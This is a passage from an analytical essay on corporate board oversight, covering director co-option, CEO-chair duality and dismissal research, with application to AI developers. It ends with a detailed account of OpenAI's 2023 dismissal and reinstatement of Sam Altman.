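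In 2000 the board of Cardinal Health, a healthcare company, had 13 directors, ten of them independent by the usual definition. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, went to the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job at his own firm. Another had studied the same subject as the chief executive at that university, and three more had other informal ties. That left five of the 13 directors with no formal or informal ties to the chief executive.

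A version of the study in Kim's dissertation gives the effects in dollars. Companies whose boards were independent on the usual definition but failed the social test paid their chief executives about $4.1 million more a year than those whose boards passed both, when average pay was $12.8 million. The extra pay that went with social ties also went with slightly lower profits over the next three years. That is not what one would expect if the companies were paying more for better chief executives who also preferred to work with people like themselves.

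The study's evidence on dismissal is weaker than its evidence on pay. According to the published abstract, boards without social ties responded more strongly to poor performance when deciding whether to replace the chief executive. In the dissertation, that difference has a p-value of 0.18. If social ties had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance almost one time in five. Kim calls the result only suggestive.

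It also measures similarity rather than friendship. Two people born in the same part of the country who both studied business would count as tied even if they had never met. It could miss real ties too, because a director with missing biographical details counted as having no tie, and the researchers could find an academic subject for only 58% of directors.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, used more concrete connections and a much larger sample, again of about 1,500 companies. They counted links between directors and the chief executive through other boards, earlier jobs, education, and charities or clubs. More powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors who had such links to them. Companies with more of these links made more acquisitions that destroyed value. They were also worth less, particularly where nothing else made up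 for weak oversight by the board.

To get closer to cause and effect, Fracassi and Tate looked at companies where a director had died or retired. A death changes the number of ties between a board and its chief executive for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. If a company's value rises after it loses a director who went to college with the chief executive, but not after it loses one with no such link, the tie was probably doing harm. Retirements are weaker evidence, because directors may retire when they see trouble coming. After either a death or a retirement, the chief executive may also influence who replaces the director.

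A company can also create a tie with a director after they join the board. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives earned more, and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance, at companies that donated to charities connected with their independent directors than at companies that did not. It also found that companies with weaker governance were more likely to make these donations, so the donations may result from a compliant board as well as help create one.

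A chief executive's connections elsewhere in business may also protect her from dismissal. The University of Arkansas's *Highly Connected CEOs More Likely to Broker Mergers and Acquisitions* describes research on how central chief executives are in business networks generally. Acquisitions by better-connected chief executives lost more money for their own shareholders, but their boards were unlikely to dismiss them. The researchers thought powerful friends, control over information and other resources had probably protected these executives.

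### How rarely do boards dismiss anyone?

A dismissal rate of only about one chief executive in forty each year may mean that boards are too timid, or that most chief executives are good enough to keep. Lucian Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model to find out how much reluctance among directors would explain so few dismissals. As in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the directors judge the chief executive's ability from the company's results. They replace her when the expected gain exceeds what they see as the cost, which includes both real expenses to the company and their own reluctance to act.

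Taylor could match the dismissals that actually happened only by assuming that the average board behaved as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of this to entrenchment rather than any real cost. Such a board would keep its chief executive even if a replacement would add $150 million at a real cost of $30 million. Taylor estimated that shareholders would be about 3% richer if the whole perceived cost disappeared.

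His answer depends on how many chief executives are really dismissed. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen asked how many departing chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well, instead of trying to sort departures into forced and voluntary.

Jenter and Lewellen estimate that between 38% and 55% of all chief executive departures are performance-induced, meaning that they would not have happened if the company had prospered. That is far more than earlier researchers had classed as forced. For example, if 120 of 1,000 chief executives leave in a year, 70 of them might have left even if all their companies had prospered, because people also retire or change jobs in good times. The other 50 departures, or 42% of the total, would then be performance-induced, even if newspapers reported only 25 dismissals.

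Their estimate includes quiet exits, so it makes boards look less passive. When a chief executive retires after two bad years "to spend time with her family", the chairman may have pressed her to leave. Some of the 50 may have left without any pressure from the board, so the estimate is not a count of dismissals either. But if directors quietly push out many more chief executives than they publicly dismiss, Taylor's $200 million is too high. Coles and colleagues would also have missed every chief executive over 60 whose board persuaded her to retire early.

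However, Jenter and Lewellen also found that directors seem to learn slowly how able a chief executive is, so a bad one can stay for years before the board reacts.

### Boards that had to change

The listing rules that followed the accounting scandals offered a better test than a simple comparison of boards, because boards without an independent majority or an independent nominating committee had to adopt whichever they lacked, even if their chief executives objected. Many other boards already had both.

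Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, compared companies that already complied with the rules and companies that had to change, before and after the rules took effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a terrible year raised the chance of dismissal by two percentage points in both groups before the rules, and afterwards by three points at the compliant companies and five at the others. The increase from two points to three is the estimate of what would have happened without the rules, so the estimated effect of the rules is the extra two points at the companies that had to change. Guo and Masulis found that dismissals did become more sensitive to performance at those companies. An independent nominating committee helped even where most directors were already independent, and the effect was stronger where the chief executive had sat on that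 committee.

This is the best evidence that taking appointments away from the chief executive improves oversight, but it does not come from a randomised trial. The companies that had to change had previously preferred less independent boards, and the other reforms of the period, such as making chief executives certify the accounts, may have affected these companies more than others.

Coles and colleagues used the same rules and seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. Companies mostly complied by adding independent directors, which increased co-option because the new directors joined after the chief executive. To isolate the effect of co-option, Coles and colleagues measured how its link with pay or dismissals changed at companies that already complied. They treated that change as the effect of the other reforms and subtracted it from the link at companies that had to change. More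 co-option was still associated with higher pay and with dismissals that depended less on poor performance, though the dismissal result was only marginally significant. The pay estimate is hard to take literally because it implies that going from no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted board would more than double the chief executive's pay.

The two findings are compatible. Guo and Masulis compared a company's new board with its old one, which often had more executives and business partners. Coles and colleagues compared directors who joined after the chief executive with those already on the board when she took the job. A new independent director may well be a better monitor than the company executive he replaces, but a worse one than an independent director who helped to hire the chief executive.

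Companies can also obey such rules and still keep a friendly board. In an essay, Kim and Hwang studied companies whose directors with business ties had to leave audit committees. Companies that chose replacements with social ties to the chief executive then did more earnings management, or adjusting the accounts to report the profits they wanted, than companies that chose replacements without such ties. The rules covered financial and family ties, so a chief executive who wanted a sympathetic audit committee could still seek people with social ties, such as former classmates.

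### When loyalty may help

Some researchers find that co-option has benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that co-opted boards promote innovation, because a manager who is less afraid of losing her job can back research that may fail. In preliminary results, Coles and colleagues also found that among companies that relied heavily on research or on knowledge specific to the business, those whose boards were more co-opted had a higher market value relative to their assets.

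This objection matters for AI developers because they depend on research more than most companies do. A chief executive who expects to be dismissed after one failed project will avoid ambitious ones, which may hurt shareholders. But the job security that lets her take on ambitious projects also protects her if she releases a model after too little testing. The company bears most of the cost of a failed research project, but an unsafe model can also harm outsiders, and patents and share prices don't measure their losses.

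### From share prices to danger

Nearly all this research judges a board's oversight by how much more likely it becomes to dismiss the chief executive when shareholders' returns fall. Suppose an AI developer's chief executive cuts safety testing of a new model from eight weeks to two, beats a rival to market and doubles the company's revenue. She has performed well financially, so a board that responds strongly to financial performance should be even less likely than other boards to dismiss her. Stricter financial oversight could even push her to rush testing.

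The reasons directors go along with a chief executive on profits probably apply to safety too. A director who owes her his seat, or has known her for thirty years, will find it awkward to oppose her on either. A board that would not act on a collapse in the share price, which is public and easy to measure, also seems unlikely to act on safety test results, which may be open to dispute. This is an inference, though, and it could be wrong for directors who joined a board because they worried about safety.

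Statistics on AI developers will not soon show whether a chief executive's influence over appointments weakens oversight, because dismissals are too rare. At a dismissal rate of 2.5% a year, ten companies would together dismiss about one chief executive in five years.

Co-option is also a poor guide where the chief executive founded the company, because every director added since the founding joined after the chief executive did. At Meta, it cannot distinguish directors Zuckerberg wanted from those he merely accepted. Anthropic's chief executive is also a founder, but a separate trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and the formula would count the trust's choices as co-opted too. For companies like these, it is more useful to find out who proposed each director, who elected them and who can remove them.

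## Does it matter whether the chief executive also chairs the board?

The chair is the director who runs the board, and normally calls the meetings, sets the agenda, decides which papers the other directors read beforehand, and leads the discussion. At many American companies the chair is also the chief executive, an arrangement researchers call CEO duality. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that combined the two jobs fell from 77% to just over half in 15 years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chairman and CEO* (2016). Tellez's *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* gives the share as 46% at the end of 2025.

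If the founder of the medical pump company had also chaired its board, she could have put the battery fault last on a long agenda, left the April test results out of the board papers, and asked only engineers who agreed with her to speak. The other four directors could still have demanded the results and outvoted her. But they would have needed to know the results existed, and they would have had to arrange a discussion of her future without the help of their chair.

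### The case for each arrangement

People who want to separate the two jobs say that a chief executive cannot lead the body that judges her. *Leadership structure* (Brickley, Coles and Jarrell, 1997) quotes the economist Michael Jensen, who argued that the chair oversees the chief executive's hiring, firing, evaluation and pay, and that a chief executive cannot do this for herself without a conflict of interest. Jensen wanted an independent chair to have at least the right to propose new directors and committee assignments, and to set the agenda jointly with the chief executive. Benjamin Rosen, who chaired the computer maker Compaq when it fired its chief executive in 1991, told Congress that where one person holds both jobs, "management has de facto control".

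Brickley and colleagues thought that reformers had overlooked the drawbacks of separating the two roles. The chief executive knows more about the company than anyone else, so a separate chair has to learn much of it from her, a slow process that is never complete. An outside chair also creates a new agency problem, because he gains a lot of power over the company, usually with less money and reputation at stake than the chief executive, and somebody then has to watch him. If the two disagree, staff and investors may not know who is in charge, and if the company does badly, it is harder to tell whom to blame. A separate chair also has to be paid, although the $300,000 that General Motors paid its outside chair in 1993 was trivial for a company of its size.

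They also pointed out that many companies use the position of chair as a reward. The old chief executive hands over the job but stays on as chair for a year or two while the board watches the new one. If she does well, she becomes chair and the old chief executive leaves, but if she does badly, the board can remove her before she has gained much power. At the investment bank Merrill Lynch, Daniel Tully became chief executive in February 1992 and chair in June 1993, when his predecessor left the board. A rule that required every company to separate the two jobs would take this reward away.

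### Who the separate chairs were

To see how common this was, Brickley and colleagues looked up who chaired 661 large American companies at the end of 1988.

| Who chaired the board | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | 535 | 80.9% |
| A former chief executive or president | 61 | 9.2% |
| A founder, another former officer, or the head of a parent company | 15 | 2.3% |
| Someone who had never worked for the company | 17 | 2.6% |
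| Nobody | 33 | 5.0% |

Only 17 of the 93 separate chairs came from outside, and most of those had a large shareholding or had sat on the board for many years. Brickley and colleagues found no large company whose chair was an outside director without special ties to it. They argued that such chairs probably don't suit most large companies, because doing without them would hardly have lasted so long at so many competing companies if it wasted shareholders' money. The practice's survival is weak evidence if managerial power theory is right, because chief executives influence whether their company has an outside chair to restrain them. The practice has also become less common since 1988.

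The study then followed 50 chief executives who had been in the job for less than three years in 1988 and did not yet chair their boards. Within five years, 24 had also become chair, and 7 had left both the job and the board. Most of the others had lost their companies to a takeover, moved to another seat on the board, or served under a founder or long-time officer who kept the chair. The typical company whose chief executive became chair had returned 5.4% a year to shareholders before the promotion, compared with −28.4% a year for the typical company whose chief executive left.

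These promotions make it hard to compare companies with combined and separate chairs. A chief executive who holds both jobs has often already proved herself to the board, while one with a separate chair is still being evaluated, so her company may do better for reasons unrelated to the combined role. In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) found a similar pattern in data from 1918 to 2011. The longer chief executives served, the more likely they were to become chair. Their boards also became less independent during their tenure, especially after good results, much as Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts.

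### The effect on profits and share prices

Brickley and colleagues found little difference in performance between companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and those that separated the jobs. Most of the differences favoured combining them. In 1988 the median return on capital was 15.2% at companies that combined the jobs and 13.8% at those that separated them. Over the next three years the figures were 12.6% and 12.4%. Comparing each company with others in its industry removed most of the differences.

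They also found that share prices, on average, did not react clearly to 102 announcements that a company would split the jobs, or to 162 that it would combine them. This is weak evidence that investors didn't care, because in 76 of the 102 splits the old chief executive was simply handing over to a successor and staying on as chair, as investors may well have expected. Only five of the splits were the kind reformers wanted, in which a company takes the chair away from a sitting chief executive and gives it to somebody else.

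*Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 31 studies of board leadership, with 69 samples and a total sample size of 12,915. It found little evidence of a systematic link between who chairs the board and how well the company does. According to the summary in Bosner's *Board Composition, Structure, And Financial Performance* (2007), this was true for both large and small companies, and whether the studies used accounting profits or share prices.

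Later research has done little to change this. *CEO Duality* (Krause, Semadeni and Cannella, 2014) reviewed the causes and consequences of combining the jobs and concluded that researchers still did not understand a good deal about it. Tellez cites a review of 314 studies whose results were positive, negative or null, depending on the methods and the setting. The newest meta-analysis, *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026), combined 139 studies of 45,889 companies and found that the correlations between boards' formal characteristics and financial performance were too small to matter in practice. What boards did mattered more. Boards that put advice and contacts ahead of monitoring tended to encourage strategic risk-taking, and their companies tended to perform better, while boards that put monitoring first tended to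 hold risk-taking back.

### When competition suddenly increases

Having the chief executive chair the board can matter under some conditions even if the average effect is zero. Yang and Zhao (2014), in *CEO duality and firm performance*, studied American companies that suddenly faced more competition when a free trade agreement removed tariffs between the United States and Canada in 1989. The companies are unlikely to have chosen their chairs with the agreement in mind, because it had nearly failed. More Canadians opposed it than supported it, but the opponents split their votes between two parties in the 1988 election.

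*When Does CEO Duality Add Value?*, a working paper on the same agreement, shows how such a comparison works. It followed 424 large companies from 1984 to 1993 and measured each one's market value relative to its assets. Companies whose industries had enjoyed higher tariffs lost more protection, so the agreement should have affected them more. The main estimate was roughly

change in value = (−5.32 + 5.35 × combined) × tariff

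where "combined" is 1 if the chief executive chaired the board in 1988 and 0 if not, and "tariff" is the old American tariff on competing Canadian goods. At the average tariff of 1.11%, a company with a separate chair lost about 5.9% of its value, while one with a combined chair lost almost nothing. Yang and Zhao's published estimate of the advantage is smaller, at 3–4%. They found a larger advantage where information was costlier to pass on, as the case for combining the jobs predicts, and also where the company was otherwise better governed.

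Companies chose their own chairs, even though they did not choose the trade agreement. If many chief executives were made chair because they had already performed well, their companies may have coped better with Canadian competition because they had abler managers. The working paper partly answers this objection by looking only at companies that kept the same arrangement from 1984 to 1991, among which those that combined the jobs had a larger advantage. This excludes companies in the middle of a handover, but companies that always combine the jobs may still differ from those that never do.

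This is the best evidence for letting the chief executives of AI developers chair their boards, because these companies also face fierce competition and do work that outsiders find hard to follow. But the evidence is about value to shareholders, and a chief executive who can decide quickly because nobody else controls the board's agenda can also release a model quickly.

### The effect on dismissal

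Combining the two jobs seems to make a failing chief executive harder to remove. Goyal and Park (2002), in *Board leadership structure and CEO turnover*, found that chief executives were significantly less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance if they also chaired the board. They concluded that boards without an independent leader struggle to remove poor managers.

As with co-opted boards, part of this difference may reflect a good record, because companies often add the title of chair after several good years. A new chief executive whose predecessor still chairs the board is supposed to be easy to remove. Tellez's finding that chief executives who chair their boards stay about three years longer has the same weakness, because those who stay longer are more likely to be made chair. Boards can still remove a chief executive who is also chair, as those of IBM, General Motors, Kodak,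 American Express and Westinghouse did in the early 1990s. Critics replied that more independent boards would have done it sooner.

Britain provides a rough test of what happens when companies come under pressure to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. In December 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code that advised listed companies not to give both jobs to one person, and to have at least three outside directors. *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance and Top Management Turnover* (Dahya, McConnell and Travlos, 2002) found that companies replaced their chief executives more often afterwards. Because the code recommended both changes, the outside directors may explain more of that increase than the new chairs do. *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?* describes a later study of 1,124 British industrial companies, which found no improvement in performance among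 those that split the jobs.

Having a separate chair could affect who gets dismissed without detectably affecting profits, because it would change the outcome at so few companies. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a terrible year, and that a separate chair raises the chance of dismissal at those companies from 3% to 5%. That is a big change in how boards behave, but it produces only two more dismissals. Even if both new chief executives raise the value of their companies by 10%, the average gain across all 1,000 companies is 0.02%, which is too small for any study of this kind to detect.

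Gains and losses can also cancel out, since some dismissals are mistakes. Firth, Wong and Yang (2014), in *The double-edged sword of CEO/chairperson duality in corporatized state-owned firms*, found that highly profitable Chinese companies also changed leaders less often when they combined the jobs, and a change at these companies would probably have done harm. And if companies mostly choose the arrangement that suits them, those that combine the jobs and those that separate them will perform about equally well, even though many would do worse if they had to switch.

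A board's power to dismiss its chief executive is useful mainly in the rare years when it needs to use it, so the lack of an effect on profits is a poor reason to ignore who chairs the board when assessing accountability.

### The lead independent director

Many companies whose chief executive also chairs the board appoint a lead independent director, an outsider who speaks for the other outside directors. *Board Leadership*, a textbook chapter, describes this person as a link between the outside directors and the chief executive, who consults the lead director on the agenda for board meetings. Defenders of combining the two roles say a company doesn't need a separate chair if it has a lead independent director, a majority of independent directors, and regular meetings without management.

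How well a lead independent director can substitute for an independent chair depends on the powers that come with the title. Suppose a lead director wants an hour on failed safety tests and the chief executive offers ten minutes at the end of the meeting. If the director has only the right to be consulted, the chief executive can hold him to ten minutes. If the company's rules let him approve the agenda, call a meeting himself and hire an outside expert, he has most of an independent chair's powers. He still would not lead the full board's discussion, and the chief executive would be in the room for most of it. Since 2010, American listed companies have had to disclose whether they have a lead independent director and what he does, so outsiders can check the powers as well as the title.

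### Separate chairs who are not independent

A separate chair may be no more independent than a combined one. *Separate, But Not Independent* (Daily and Dalton, 1997) compared large American companies and found no evidence that boards with separate chairs were more independent. The separate chair was often the former chief executive, often owned a lot of shares, and was often related to a current executive. In 2009, 37% of S&P 500 companies had a separate chair but only 16% had a truly independent one, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

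Some of these ties can help a chair challenge the chief executive. A former chief executive can understand the business without relying on his successor's account of it, and sometimes he takes his old job back. But he may also defend his own past decisions, or be slow to admit that he chose the wrong successor. A relative of the chief executive has the clearest reason not to act. A large shareholder has a strong reason to act on falling profits but may be reluctant to delay a profitable product.

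Even an outside chair may not see it as their job to confront the chief executive. *Being the CEO's boss* (Krause, 2016) quotes the view that a chair is there to make the board productive and to "help the CEO be successful". A chair who sees the job that way may give excellent advice but is unlikely to be the first to suggest dismissing the chief executive.

The title also doesn't show who chose the chair, who can remove him, or who picks the other directors. Control over nominations may matter more than who chairs the board. Guo and Masulis found that independent nominating committees made dismissals more sensitive to poor results, and a company can have such a committee whether or not its chief executive is also the chair.

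Most of these studies would count Anthropic as a company that separates the two jobs. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is its president and chair, according to Financial Express's report on its prospectus. She is also his sister, so she has two of the ties that Daily and Dalton described, as well as a senior job in the management that the board oversees. According to KSL, Anthropic also has a lead independent director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Companies usually create that post because the chief executive chairs the board, but it is just as useful when the chair is another executive.

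## Why did OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman not hold?

OpenAI had a separate chair and chief executive in November 2023. Sam Altman was chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, chaired the board. On 17 November the other four directors announced that they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. By the night of 21 November Altman had his job back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

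Much of the evidence about those five days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI whose own company now competes with it, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Former directors and executives testified, and the court released private messages from the time. But Musk's lawyers had reason to make Altman look dishonest, and most of the witnesses had taken a side in 2023.

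### Four votes out of six

OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a for-profit company underneath it, and the nonprofit's directors governed both. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had pledged to invest $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and neither it nor Altman could vote the directors out. The directors were legally freer to dismiss their chief executive than the directors of most companies.

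The four directors who dismissed Altman were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. All except Sutskever were independent directors and held no equity in OpenAI. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They were a majority of the six directors, so the other two, Altman and Brockman, could not have outvoted them. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion.

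The directors gave the public a short explanation with no examples. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published, they accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said this had made it harder for them to do their job.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, cite reports that by Saturday the directors wanted Altman back because investors and staff were pressing them. But by Sunday evening, Murati was telling Altman that the directors were convinced of their decision. He asked why, in that case, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.

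The trial exhibits in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* include text messages between Murati and Altman. Murati told him the directors had said they wanted a new chief executive that night, and that they didn't want her. She had apparently already rehired Altman, because he asked whether D'Angelo knew she had, and she said yes. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati told Altman she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision.

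That night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Shortly before midnight, Altman texted Murati that the staff needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". He thought this was the best chance of getting OpenAI back. If it failed, he wrote, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip", meaning the computing power and the rights to the technology. He had asked earlier that evening whether the team should send the directors a letter, so the petition built on an existing plan.

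At 1:16 a.m. Murati asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees "with the same compensation". She told him the organisers would take this out of the public letter and tell people privately. Nadella confirmed it in the morning. In the published letter, as Fan and Nguyen quote it, the signatories mention Microsoft's assurance of jobs but not the matching pay.

By early Monday nearly 500 people had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. The total kept rising, to nearly 670 of 700 employees according to Fan and Nguyen, or more than 750 according to Field. Either count represents nearly all the staff. Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

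The two sides settled on Tuesday night. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. When OpenAI later announced the new board, it gave Microsoft a non-voting observer and promised an independent review.

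### What the directors had against Altman

Toner set out the directors' case in a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he also gave them inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

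In October 2023 Toner published a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. She accepted that he could offer an innocent explanation for any one incident. The directors objected to the incidents taken together, because Altman was also their main source of information about the company. Piedmont Exedra reported similar testimony from McCauley: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

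The directors therefore needed other sources of information. Toner said two executives began confiding in them that October and sent screenshots to support their claims. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo and, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sent it only to the independent directors. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever answered "Termination" when lawyers asked what action he had thought appropriate, according to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025).

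By Field's account, much of Sutskever's material came from Murati. She had given Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022, mostly about constant changes of priority and decisions made behind her back. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his own concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Senior managers therefore had doubts about Altman long before the independent directors heard them in any detail. The board got the information it needed to judge him, but it came late and from people who were afraid to be seen providing it.

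Murati's deposition supports the directors on several points. When lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Her most specific allegation concerned safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and that he had not been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

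Murati's sworn testimony is better evidence than the complaints about Altman's manner, because it concerns one statement that a lawyer could confirm or deny, and because she had publicly backed his return. It does not prove that he meant to deceive her. She also testified that her concerns were "completely management related", and she now runs a competing company.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues on 19 November that the dispute had grown out of bruised egos and fights over computing chips, according to *Why Sam Altman was fired*. One of the press accounts that Fan and Nguyen cite described a clash between Altman's commercial plans and Sutskever's attachment to the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever may have had grievances of both kinds, but these would not make the screenshots false. They also do not explain why Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who were not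 competing for chips, voted the same way.

Toner still defends the vote. When a podcast host asked her in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she answered "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). His account from the time of the dismissal is less clear. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a *New Yorker* article in which people on a call recalled the directors pressing Altman to admit a pattern of deception. They remembered him replying that he couldn't change his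 personality. Altman did not recall saying this but did not deny it.

The new board based its answer on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that hired the firm in December 2023. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including some with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the report itself.

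WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down. Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors and customers had not caused the decision. The directors had acted quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

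The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately recounted the directors' decision and their reasons. This confirms that they thought he had not been candid, but not that they were right. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not mandate removal, but few things oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive. The directors could dismiss him simply because they concluded that someone else would do the job better.

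Taylor relied on the review when the makers of Toner's 2024 interview asked him to respond. He repeated that the decision had not been based on concerns about product safety and, as Transformer noted, did not address her particular claims. Toner complained that the directors could not trust what Altman told them about safety processes. They could reach that view without thinking any particular product was dangerous, so she and the review can both be right.

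The committee that commissioned the review had a stake in its outcome. Both members had joined the board in the settlement that reinstated Altman, so a finding that he had deceived the old board would have called their first decision into question. WilmerHale may have been entirely fair, but outsiders cannot check because they have only the summary. After the review, the board gave Altman back his board seat, less than four months after he lost it.

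### Why nearly everyone signed

Many employees probably had confidence in Altman. Brockman and three others left on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job, so its offer can't explain their resignations. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online to show support for him.

A signature on the letter is much weaker evidence of confidence in Altman. Murati signed first, although she had supplied much of the case against him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. In the passages that Fan and Nguyen quote from the letter, the signatories attack the directors' competence rather than defend Altman's honesty.

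Toner thought money had influenced some of the staff. OpenAI was about to hold a tender offer, in which investors buy equity that employees could not otherwise easily sell, and the sale would not go ahead if the company collapsed. Murati's message to Nadella about matching compensation also suggests that the organisers expected people to ask about pay.

But equity gave employees a reason to save OpenAI, whoever led it. An engineer waiting to sell her equity would have done just as well under a new chief executive if everybody else had stayed, so she had to estimate how many of her colleagues would leave.

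Suppose an OpenAI employee has equity worth $3 million if most of her colleagues stay and nothing if they leave. A job elsewhere would give her $500,000 in place of that equity. If she thinks the chance of a mass departure is below five in six, she should stay, because her equity is worth more than $500,000 on average. If Microsoft offers her a package worth $2 million instead, she should leave once she puts that chance above one in three. Her colleagues can make the same calculation, so a list of 500 employees threatening to leave may be enough to persuade most of the rest to join them.

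These figures are invented, but they show why equity and Microsoft's offer were more powerful together than either would have been alone. Signing was also a much smaller step than leaving. An employee who didn't want to work at Microsoft could still sign, hoping the threat would bring Altman back and save the sale. The signatures therefore don't show how many people would have left.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to quit believable. Few employers could have taken on OpenAI's whole staff and given them the computing power to continue their work. Nadella told CNBC that he was open to OpenAI's people staying or coming to Microsoft, according to The Verge's *Read Microsoft's internal memos about the chaos at OpenAI* (2023). The timing also suggests that the offer mattered. On Sunday evening Murati told Altman that a letter wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone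 quits". By early Monday, after the offer and the first 500 signatures, she told Scott that the board was close to resigning, but the directors held out for another day and a half.

Toner also believed that many employees were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Zvi reports that Sutskever sent his evidence as disappearing messages, which suggests he shared this fear. There is little direct evidence that employees signed the open letter out of fear, and Toner may not be impartial, since she lost her board seat to the people who collected the signatures. Still, colleagues could see who had not signed, which made refusing riskier than it would have been in a secret ballot.

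### How the directors lost the argument

The directors' secrecy made all these pressures harder to resist. Toner said they told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. She may have been right that a vote discussed openly would never have taken place. But the secrecy left the directors with no allies ready to speak for them on Friday afternoon.

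Altman and Brockman, by contrast, knew the staff and started calling them. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were telling employees there had been "an evil coup". In the *New Yorker* article that Zvi quotes, Altman described his house that weekend as a "sort of government-in-exile" and said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. The staff heard Altman's side at length from Altman himself, but heard the directors' side mainly from a brief announcement.

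Murati was best placed to explain the decision because she was interim chief executive and knew much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to it. By Toner's account, Murati would not serve unless the directors could legitimise the decision, but Toner thought Murati was the one who could do so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's successor, Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

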